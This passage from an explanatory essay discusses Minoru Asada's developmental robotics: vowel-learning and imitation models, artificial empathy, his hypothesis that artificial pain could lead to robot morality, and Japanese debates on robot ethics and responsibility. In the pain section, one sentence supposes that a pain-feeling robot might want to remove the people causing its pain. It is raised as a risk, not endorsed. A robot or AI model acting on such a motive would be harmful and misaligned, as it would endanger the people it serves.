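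An example with invented numbers shows why the caregiver needs both biases. It ignores the difference between the voices and places all sounds on a line from 0 to 10, with the caregiver's two vowels at 2 and 8. She says 8, and the infant tries to copy her but produces 4. Auto-mirroring moves what she hears halfway towards her own last sound, from 4 to 6. The magnet effect then moves it halfway to the nearest vowel, which is now 8 rather than 2, so she hears 7 and repeats 7. The infant shifts its next attempt halfway towards her reply, to 5.5. The table compares this with the results if she lacks one or both biases.

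| Caregiver's biases | She hears and repeats | Infant's next sound | Where the infant ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4 | 4 | 4, not a vowel |
| Magnet effect only | 3 | 3.5 | 2, the wrong vowel |
| Auto-mirroring only | 6 | 5 | about 5.3, not a vowel |
| Both | 7 | 5.5 | 8, the vowel she said |

In this example, the magnet effect alone pulls the sound toward the wrong vowel, because the infant's first attempt happens to be closer to that one. Auto-mirroring alone moves the sound past the midpoint at 5 but does not pull it to a particular vowel. JST's *Publications* lists a 2009 journal version whose title credits the caregiver's anticipation with shaping the infant's vowels.

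In this model, the infant contributes little except a willingness to copy. The caregiver supplies both the vowels and the errors that lead the infant to them. The model therefore depends on whether real parents mishear their babies in these ways, which researchers could measure, and on how often parents imitate their babies. Asada concedes that caregivers don't always imitate. To handle this, another of his group's models has the robot assume that it is being imitated and use that assumption to pick out the replies that really are imitations.

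### Are imitation and the interest in faces innate?

Newborn imitation is the hardest case for the view that infants learn to imitate. In 1977 Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that babies two to three weeks old copied an adult who stuck out their tongue or opened their mouth. They later reported similar results with newborns, the youngest less than an hour old. If babies can do this, they seem to be born with some link between the faces they see and the feeling of their own. In 2010 Asada called it a famous mystery that the two sides argued about endlessly.

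Researchers now argue about whether newborns can imitate at all. Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues tested 106 infants four times between the ages of one and nine weeks, and in 2016 reported that the infants were just as likely to make a gesture after seeing something else as after seeing the gesture itself. Meltzoff and others replied that the procedure was flawed and that the same data did show imitation of tongue protrusion. In 2021 Jacqueline Davis and colleagues pooled 336 published results. On average these favoured imitation, but they varied widely. None of the differences in method that the team examined explained the variation, though results did differ between research groups. Davis and colleagues concluded that either some laboratories know how to bring the effect out or the effect is a product of the choices researchers make in analysing their data.

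Whether newborns imitate matters more for some of Asada's models than for others. If they do not, there is no imitation at birth to explain, and Fuke's robot could be a reasonable sketch of what infants learn over months of watching their hands. If they do, the learning in Fuke's model happens too late to explain it, and the learning account has to rely on touch in the womb, as in Inui's model. Even then, someone would have to show that knowing its own face by touch is enough for a newborn to recognise another person's tongue the first time it sees one.

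Asada accepts a larger inborn element in how babies respond to faces. He agrees with the common view that babies prefer faces from birth, and claims only that they learn the detail of faces, and what it means, through communication. In a 2008 model by Masaki Ogino and colleagues, a virtual robot stores the images it saw just before and after a reward and learns which visual features distinguish them. As people interacted with it, its attention narrowed from the whole face to the eyes. An inborn preference for faces could easily be the starting point for this kind of learning.

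The learning side also assumes some inborn equipment. In their review *Fetal Origin of Sensorimotor Behavior*, Fagard, Esseily and colleagues (2018) trace infants' abilities back to movement in the womb, but they assume an innate capacity to detect and remember the consequences of one's own activity. The Osaka and Tokyo models have something similar built into their learning rules, and they also assume a human body. The two sides therefore disagree about how specific the inborn part is. The models give good reason to think it could be much less specific than a ready-made ability to imitate.

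### What the models left out

Like most of the field, the project built a separate model for each ability. For example, the robot that played peekaboo could not produce vowels, which a different robot learned. JST's *Concluding Remarks*, the project's own summary, acknowledges that a single model of all of development would have been ideal. The project judged this too difficult with the technology and knowledge of the time, so it worked on selected problems. It left for future work the question of how infants come to distinguish themselves from other people, which it considered one of the most fundamental.

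Kuniyoshi later warned that if researchers modeled each ability separately, they would still have to work out how to combine the models. He argued that one system should acquire the abilities in turn, starting before birth. He also has a hypothesis about how a baby comes to distinguish itself from others. A fetus learns to predict the sensations that its own movements cause. After birth, other people touch the baby, causing sensations that it didn't predict. These failed predictions might force its brain to represent someone else as the cause. His fetus model has acquired a representation of its own body, but the step to representing others remains a proposal.

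Asada conceded in 2010 that these separate functions left the requirements for a mind vague. He added that he had not discussed how the mirror neuron system might lead to understanding other people's intentions. Cells in this system respond both when one performs an action and when one sees others perform it. Asada referred readers to Inui for a hypothesis about what a mind requires and how a child acquires it.

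The most basic problem Asada named was emotion. His group had one robot that took pleasure in peekaboo and another that learned to connect facial expressions with its own internal states, but the researchers had given both robots an emotional state and the rules by which it changed. The robots could learn what to expect from a caregiver and which face went with which state, but this did not explain why anything should feel good or bad to them.

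## Living with robots, and how the book was received

In the decade after the book, Asada returned to the problem of emotion and considered what kind of robot people could live with. Around 2010, he was already describing the design of humanoids that live alongside people as one aim of his field. He explained what living together might require in a 2016 lecture and a 2019 paper, but it is unknown how much of this he had worked out in *ロボットという思想*.

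### The vision for 2025

When the book came out, the Japanese government had spent several years planning for life with robots. In 2004 the economy ministry published a panel's report, "Towards a Society in 2025 Where People and Robots Coexist". As Okamoto summarises it, the panel wanted robots to make up for the shortage of workers in an ageing population, help with disasters and public order, and give people a less pressured life. Such a society seemed close because Honda had unveiled P2, a walking humanoid, in 1996 and Sony had begun selling AIBO, a robot pet, in 1999.

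According to the Robot Policy Study Group (ロボット政策研究会), the industrial strategy of May 2004 valued the domestic robot market at 0.5 trillion yen and forecast that it would reach 1.8 trillion by 2010 and 6.2 trillion by 2025. The strategy also projected that robots would spread widely outside industry only around 2025. The Cabinet Office (内閣府), which used the same forecasts, acknowledged that few service robots had yet become established businesses.

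In May 2025 the Japan Robot Association (日本ロボット工業会) published *ロボット産業ビジョン 2050* ("Robot Industry Vision 2050"). It reported that robots had spread steadily in manufacturing, but it now presented coexistence with people as a vision for 2050. NEDO, a public agency for industrial technology, wrote in its 2023 action plan that a gap remained between robots and their users' needs, even after more than 30 joint government-industry projects. General-purpose household robots had not arrived by 2026 either. According to Ogata, engineers were still teaching robots one handling task at a time.

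### Artificial empathy

In his June 2016 lecture, Asada contrasted his expectations with those of the American writer Martin Ford. Ford was optimistic about technology, pointing to faster processors and larger memories, but feared a society without jobs. Asada was optimistic about society but doubted whether such quantitative improvements could lead to qualitative ones. Judging by the language models of the 2020s, he seems to have been too pessimistic about this, at least for software.

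Asada wanted robots to be partners, and thought this would require artificial empathy. He defined empathy narrowly, as representing another's emotional state in one's own body while being aware of what caused it. He illustrated the difference between empathy and sympathy with a doctor who can work out what a patient is suffering and treat it, but finds this harder when the patient is the doctor's own child.

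In Asada's model, empathy develops as a robot learns to distinguish itself from others. At first it cannot make the distinction and catches their emotions. Later it can share an emotion while knowing that it began with someone else, take the other's perspective, and feel sympathy. Asada places envy and schadenfreude, the enjoyment of another's misfortune, at the far end of the model, where emotions also depend on who belongs to one's own group.

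He also presented a 2014 brain-imaging study, which he wrote with Hideyuki Takahashi and others, of how people respond to different partners. Participants talked briefly with five partners, including a lifelike android, and then competed with them for money. The researchers linked the impression that a partner has a mind and the impression that it can read minds to different pathways in the brain. When participants thought the android had a mind, they used brain circuits for taking another's point of view. These findings are evidence about the participants, since a robot could give both impressions without empathising with anyone.

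Asada ended by asking society to accept many kinds of human mind and many kinds of ココロ. The aim on his last slide, however, is a robot with a 心, the spelling he had reserved earlier in the lecture for the minds of human adults. The choice of spelling may have been a slip, but three years later he argued for something close to that aim.

### From pain to morality

In *Artificial Pain May Induce Empathy, Morality, and Ethics in the Conscious Mind of Robots* (2019), Asada proposes that a robot could acquire a conscious mind by a route that begins with pain. The hypothesis has five steps:

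1. Engineers build a nervous system for pain into a robot, so that it can feel pain.
2. The robot develops a mirror neuron system and may then feel pain in others.
3. Emotional contagion, empathy and sympathy develop.
4. A basic form of morality emerges.
5. The robot can behave morally and becomes a proper object of moral concern.

In a shorter conference version, Asada adds a sixth step, in which people consider a legal system for robots and AI.

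The first step relies on a distinction in neuroscience between two sets of nerve pathways. One carries information about the location, strength and type of a pain. The other, which involves the amygdala and parts of the cingulate and insular cortex, makes the pain unpleasant and gives the person a reason to stop it. Asada also wants to copy the way rubbing a sore place eases pain. In the "gate theory" that Ronald Melzack and Patrick Wall proposed in 1965, signals from ordinary touch reduce the flow of pain signals through the spinal cord. A robot with a similar circuit could learn to rub itself where it hurts.

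Asada's group had built a soft touch sensor. Inside a piece of silicone rubber, a disc containing iron particles sits near four flat coils. Pressure moves the disc, which changes the coils' electrical properties, and the sensor uses these changes to estimate the force in three directions. A hammer blow produced a sharper signal than rubbing with a finger, so the two were easy to tell apart.

The sensor can therefore detect a blow, but nothing in it makes the blow bad for the robot. This is the weakest point in the argument, and Asada puts connecting detection to unpleasantness at the top of his list of unsolved technical problems. The later steps also depend on that connection. Asada cites a 2004 study in which Tania Singer and colleagues scanned people who knew that a loved one was in pain. Empathy involved only the parts of the pain network that deal with pain's unpleasantness. It did not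 involve the parts that register pain's sensory qualities, which are what Asada's sensor supplies.

By February 2020 the group had connected its sensors to the child robot Affetto, which could turn touch and pain signals into facial expressions. In Science News' *Linking sense of touch to facial movement inches robots toward 'feeling' pain*, the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio compares this to a robot that smiles when someone talks to it. He regards it as a way for a machine to communicate, which is different from computing an internal experience. According to *Artificial consciousness*, Damasio and his colleague Kingson Man have suggested instead that a machine that has to keep its own internal conditions stable could acquire a source of motivation and a way of evaluating its behaviour, somewhat like feelings. A blow would then matter somewhat to the robot, although people could still doubt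 that it felt anything.

Yue (2022), in *The Making of Imago Hominis*, objects that Asada gives no empirical evidence for either of the first two steps and assumes reductionism, the view that a feeling requires only the right physical system. This describes the paper fairly, but Asada does call the proposal a working hypothesis.

For the second step, Asada has a model of how a mirror neuron system could form. In 2011 Yukie Nagai and colleagues gave a robot blurred vision, like a young infant's, so that it could not distinguish its own movements from other people's. The robot connected the sight of a movement with the command for making it. When its vision improved, these connections remained, and seeing someone else move activated its own motor system. Asada then suggests that mirroring could extend from movements to emotions. This is a large extension, because a robot can see movements but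 has to infer feelings such as pain.

*Evolving robot empathy towards humans with motor disabilities through artificial pain generation* describes another group's robot that makes this inference without needing to feel anything. The robot watches the shoulder movements of a person with a motor injury, maps them onto its own arm, and works out which kind of "synthetic pain" to generate. It might be useful in rehabilitation.

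The third and fourth steps take the robot from sharing pain to relieving it. Ideally, the robot would see someone in a painful situation, share the emotion, remember a similar experience of its own, and act to reduce the other person's pain. But a robot hurt by someone else's pain could also relieve its own by looking away. Asada's model also allows for a robot that understands another's pain and enjoys it. Something else has to turn empathy into concern, perhaps the kind of upbringing his earlier robots received from caregivers. He admits that the moral part of the proposal is for now "a story of fantasy".

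Building a robot that can feel pain might be worse than failing to build one. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026) asks whether creating such a robot would be much like inflicting pain on it. The robot might also want to remove the sources of its pain, which could include the people who had hoped for its empathy. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a moratorium until 2050 on research into artificial consciousness, because conscious machines might suffer.

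Some people would prefer a robot that does not feel pain. In the survey *Human preferences for cognitive and emotional capabilities in robots*, seven responses (8.3 per cent) described a robot that has no feelings but understands those of people. One respondent did not expect a robot to feel pain but wanted it to understand the signs and consequences of pain. Asada's example of the doctor, who is more effective when less emotionally involved, supports this preference better than it supports his hypothesis. He could reply that the doctor learned what pain is by being hurt. It is then an open question whether a care robot can learn enough about pain from people's descriptions and behaviour, but so far no one has shown that it must suffer to do so.

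### Who answers for what a robot does?

Asada suggests that a robot that relieves others' pain could solve the problem of Isaac Asimov's first law, which forbids robots to harm people or let them come to harm. In a 1998 book on androids, Masao Kurosaki agreed that society would need to decide whom to blame and punish when a robot caused trouble. But, as Okamoto reports, he held that ethics binds only the people who make and use robots, just as an owner is responsible if their fierce dog attacks someone, or a driver if their car hits someone.

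Kurosaki gave a practical reason for this. Even if a robot could in principle have a mind like a person's, nobody would be able to build one capable of responsibility for at least several decades. His argument therefore leaves open whether Asada's fifth step might come true in the distant future. Asada himself asks how a robot could accept responsibility for an accident, but he doesn't offer an answer. Kurosaki's rule is the better guide for any robot that exists or is likely to exist soon, because a manufacturer can pay compensation and correct a design, whereas blaming the robot would mainly help the manufacturer.

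The philosopher Masayoshi Shibata raises a further difficulty for Asada. In papers from 2010, he argued that even a robot with a full mind could hardly join the human moral community, because it would not share the conditions of human life, such as birth, death, reproduction and similar bodily abilities. Feeling pain would give it only one thing in common with people. Shibata still thought people and such robots could have some ethical relationship. The American philosopher David Gunkel has since questioned whether a robot must count as either a person or a thing, and Shimizu (清水颯, 2025) discusses his work in a Japanese review essay on that question.

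Makoto Nakada was more concerned about robots already on sale. In *Autonomous Robots and Ba* (仲田, 2012), he observed that interest in robot ethics was very low in Japan and that his own students could not see why it mattered. Meanwhile, people were letting robots into their lives without knowing what assumptions the makers had built into them. AIBO's fixed set of emotions must have come from some psychological theory, but its owners did not know which one. The makers of Paro, a therapeutic robot, advertised its soothing effect, although Nakada doubted there was a consensus on which emotions are basic. He thought HRP-4C, a robot in the form of a woman, might also bring particular values into people's lives without their noticing.

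Nakada makes a similar criticism of Western writers on robot "autonomy". A robot that walks without an operator seems autonomous if one considers only its movements, but it depends entirely on people to choose the purpose of those movements.

Nakada's argument reaches Asada's own field when he discusses robots with a "theory of mind", the ability to work out what others think. He knew of no one in Japan who had examined what it would mean to sell such robots as companions. He warns that having a theory of mind is different from having a mind, and here he cites, among other works, a 2001 paper on joint attention by Nagai and Asada. He does not explain whether Nagai and Asada confuse the two or help to distinguish them. He also imagines a circular argument in which a small child believes that a robot is thinking, and researchers then cite that belief as a reason to say the robot has a mind.

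Naho Kitano had defended Japanese roboticists in 2005. As Okamoto recounts, she attributed the lack of European-style robot ethics to differences in culture and industry, and proposed an approach based on animism, in which even a manufactured thing can have a soul. Animism may help explain why robots were welcome in Japan, but that welcome makes Nakada's point more urgent, because people who welcome a robot have less reason to ask what its designers assumed.

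The pain system would need the same scrutiny. Somebody has to decide how hard a touch must be to count as painful and how the robot should respond. By then, Asada was at least working among people who asked such questions. A JST project on the legal personhood of AI and robots funded the 2019 paper. The project ran from 2017 to 2020 and reconsidered the concept of autonomy. CiNet lists his 2020 article "Rethinking Autonomy of Humans and Robots".

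### Reviews and citations

No newspaper or journal reviews of *ロボットという思想* have been found, nor have any reader comments. Later researchers do cite Asada's articles. *IKEA effect and empathy for robots*, for example, credits him with a framework for producing more genuine expressions of artificial empathy. The only confirmed citation of the book by another writer is Okamoto's 2013 footnote, where he compares it to the philosopher Minao Kukita's "synthetic ethics", a proposal to apply the constructive approach to ethics. Okamoto does not say which part of the book he means.

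Kukita came to the idea through fiction. In a 2005 paper he argued that Asimov's robot stories work because the three laws are like axioms. The robots' strange behaviour follows logically from them, so the reader has to accept the explanation. The laws are also convincing because they are abstract versions of principles that people follow, which makes the robots simplified human beings struggling with their own rules.

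In 2009 Kukita turned to real robots. He thought they were unlikely to become moral agents, because they had no intentions or purposes, and that people were unlikely to owe them moral concern, because they had no interests of their own. He considered neither impossible in theory. He still saw a good reason to try to give robots morality, because simulating how morality arises and develops might help researchers understand their own. The following year he compared this with synthetic ethology, which uses computers to recreate processes that researchers cannot observe directly, such as evolution or the development of language.

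Kukita later co-wrote a textbook, *ロボットからの倫理学入門* ("An Introduction to Ethics from Robots", 2017), which uses robots to introduce the main debates in ethics. According to a review by the science fiction writer Kusano (草野原々, 2017), the textbook starts from the premise that a robot must be an agent, and not merely follow rules, to behave morally.

Asada's pain hypothesis is more convincing as synthetic ethics than as a plan for conscious robots. A researcher could give simulated robots an internal signal that works like pain, whether or not they feel it, vary how their caregivers respond to it, and see which robots begin to help others. If many learned to avoid the sufferer instead, that would suggest that shared pain alone does not produce morality, and psychologists could look for what else children need to develop it.
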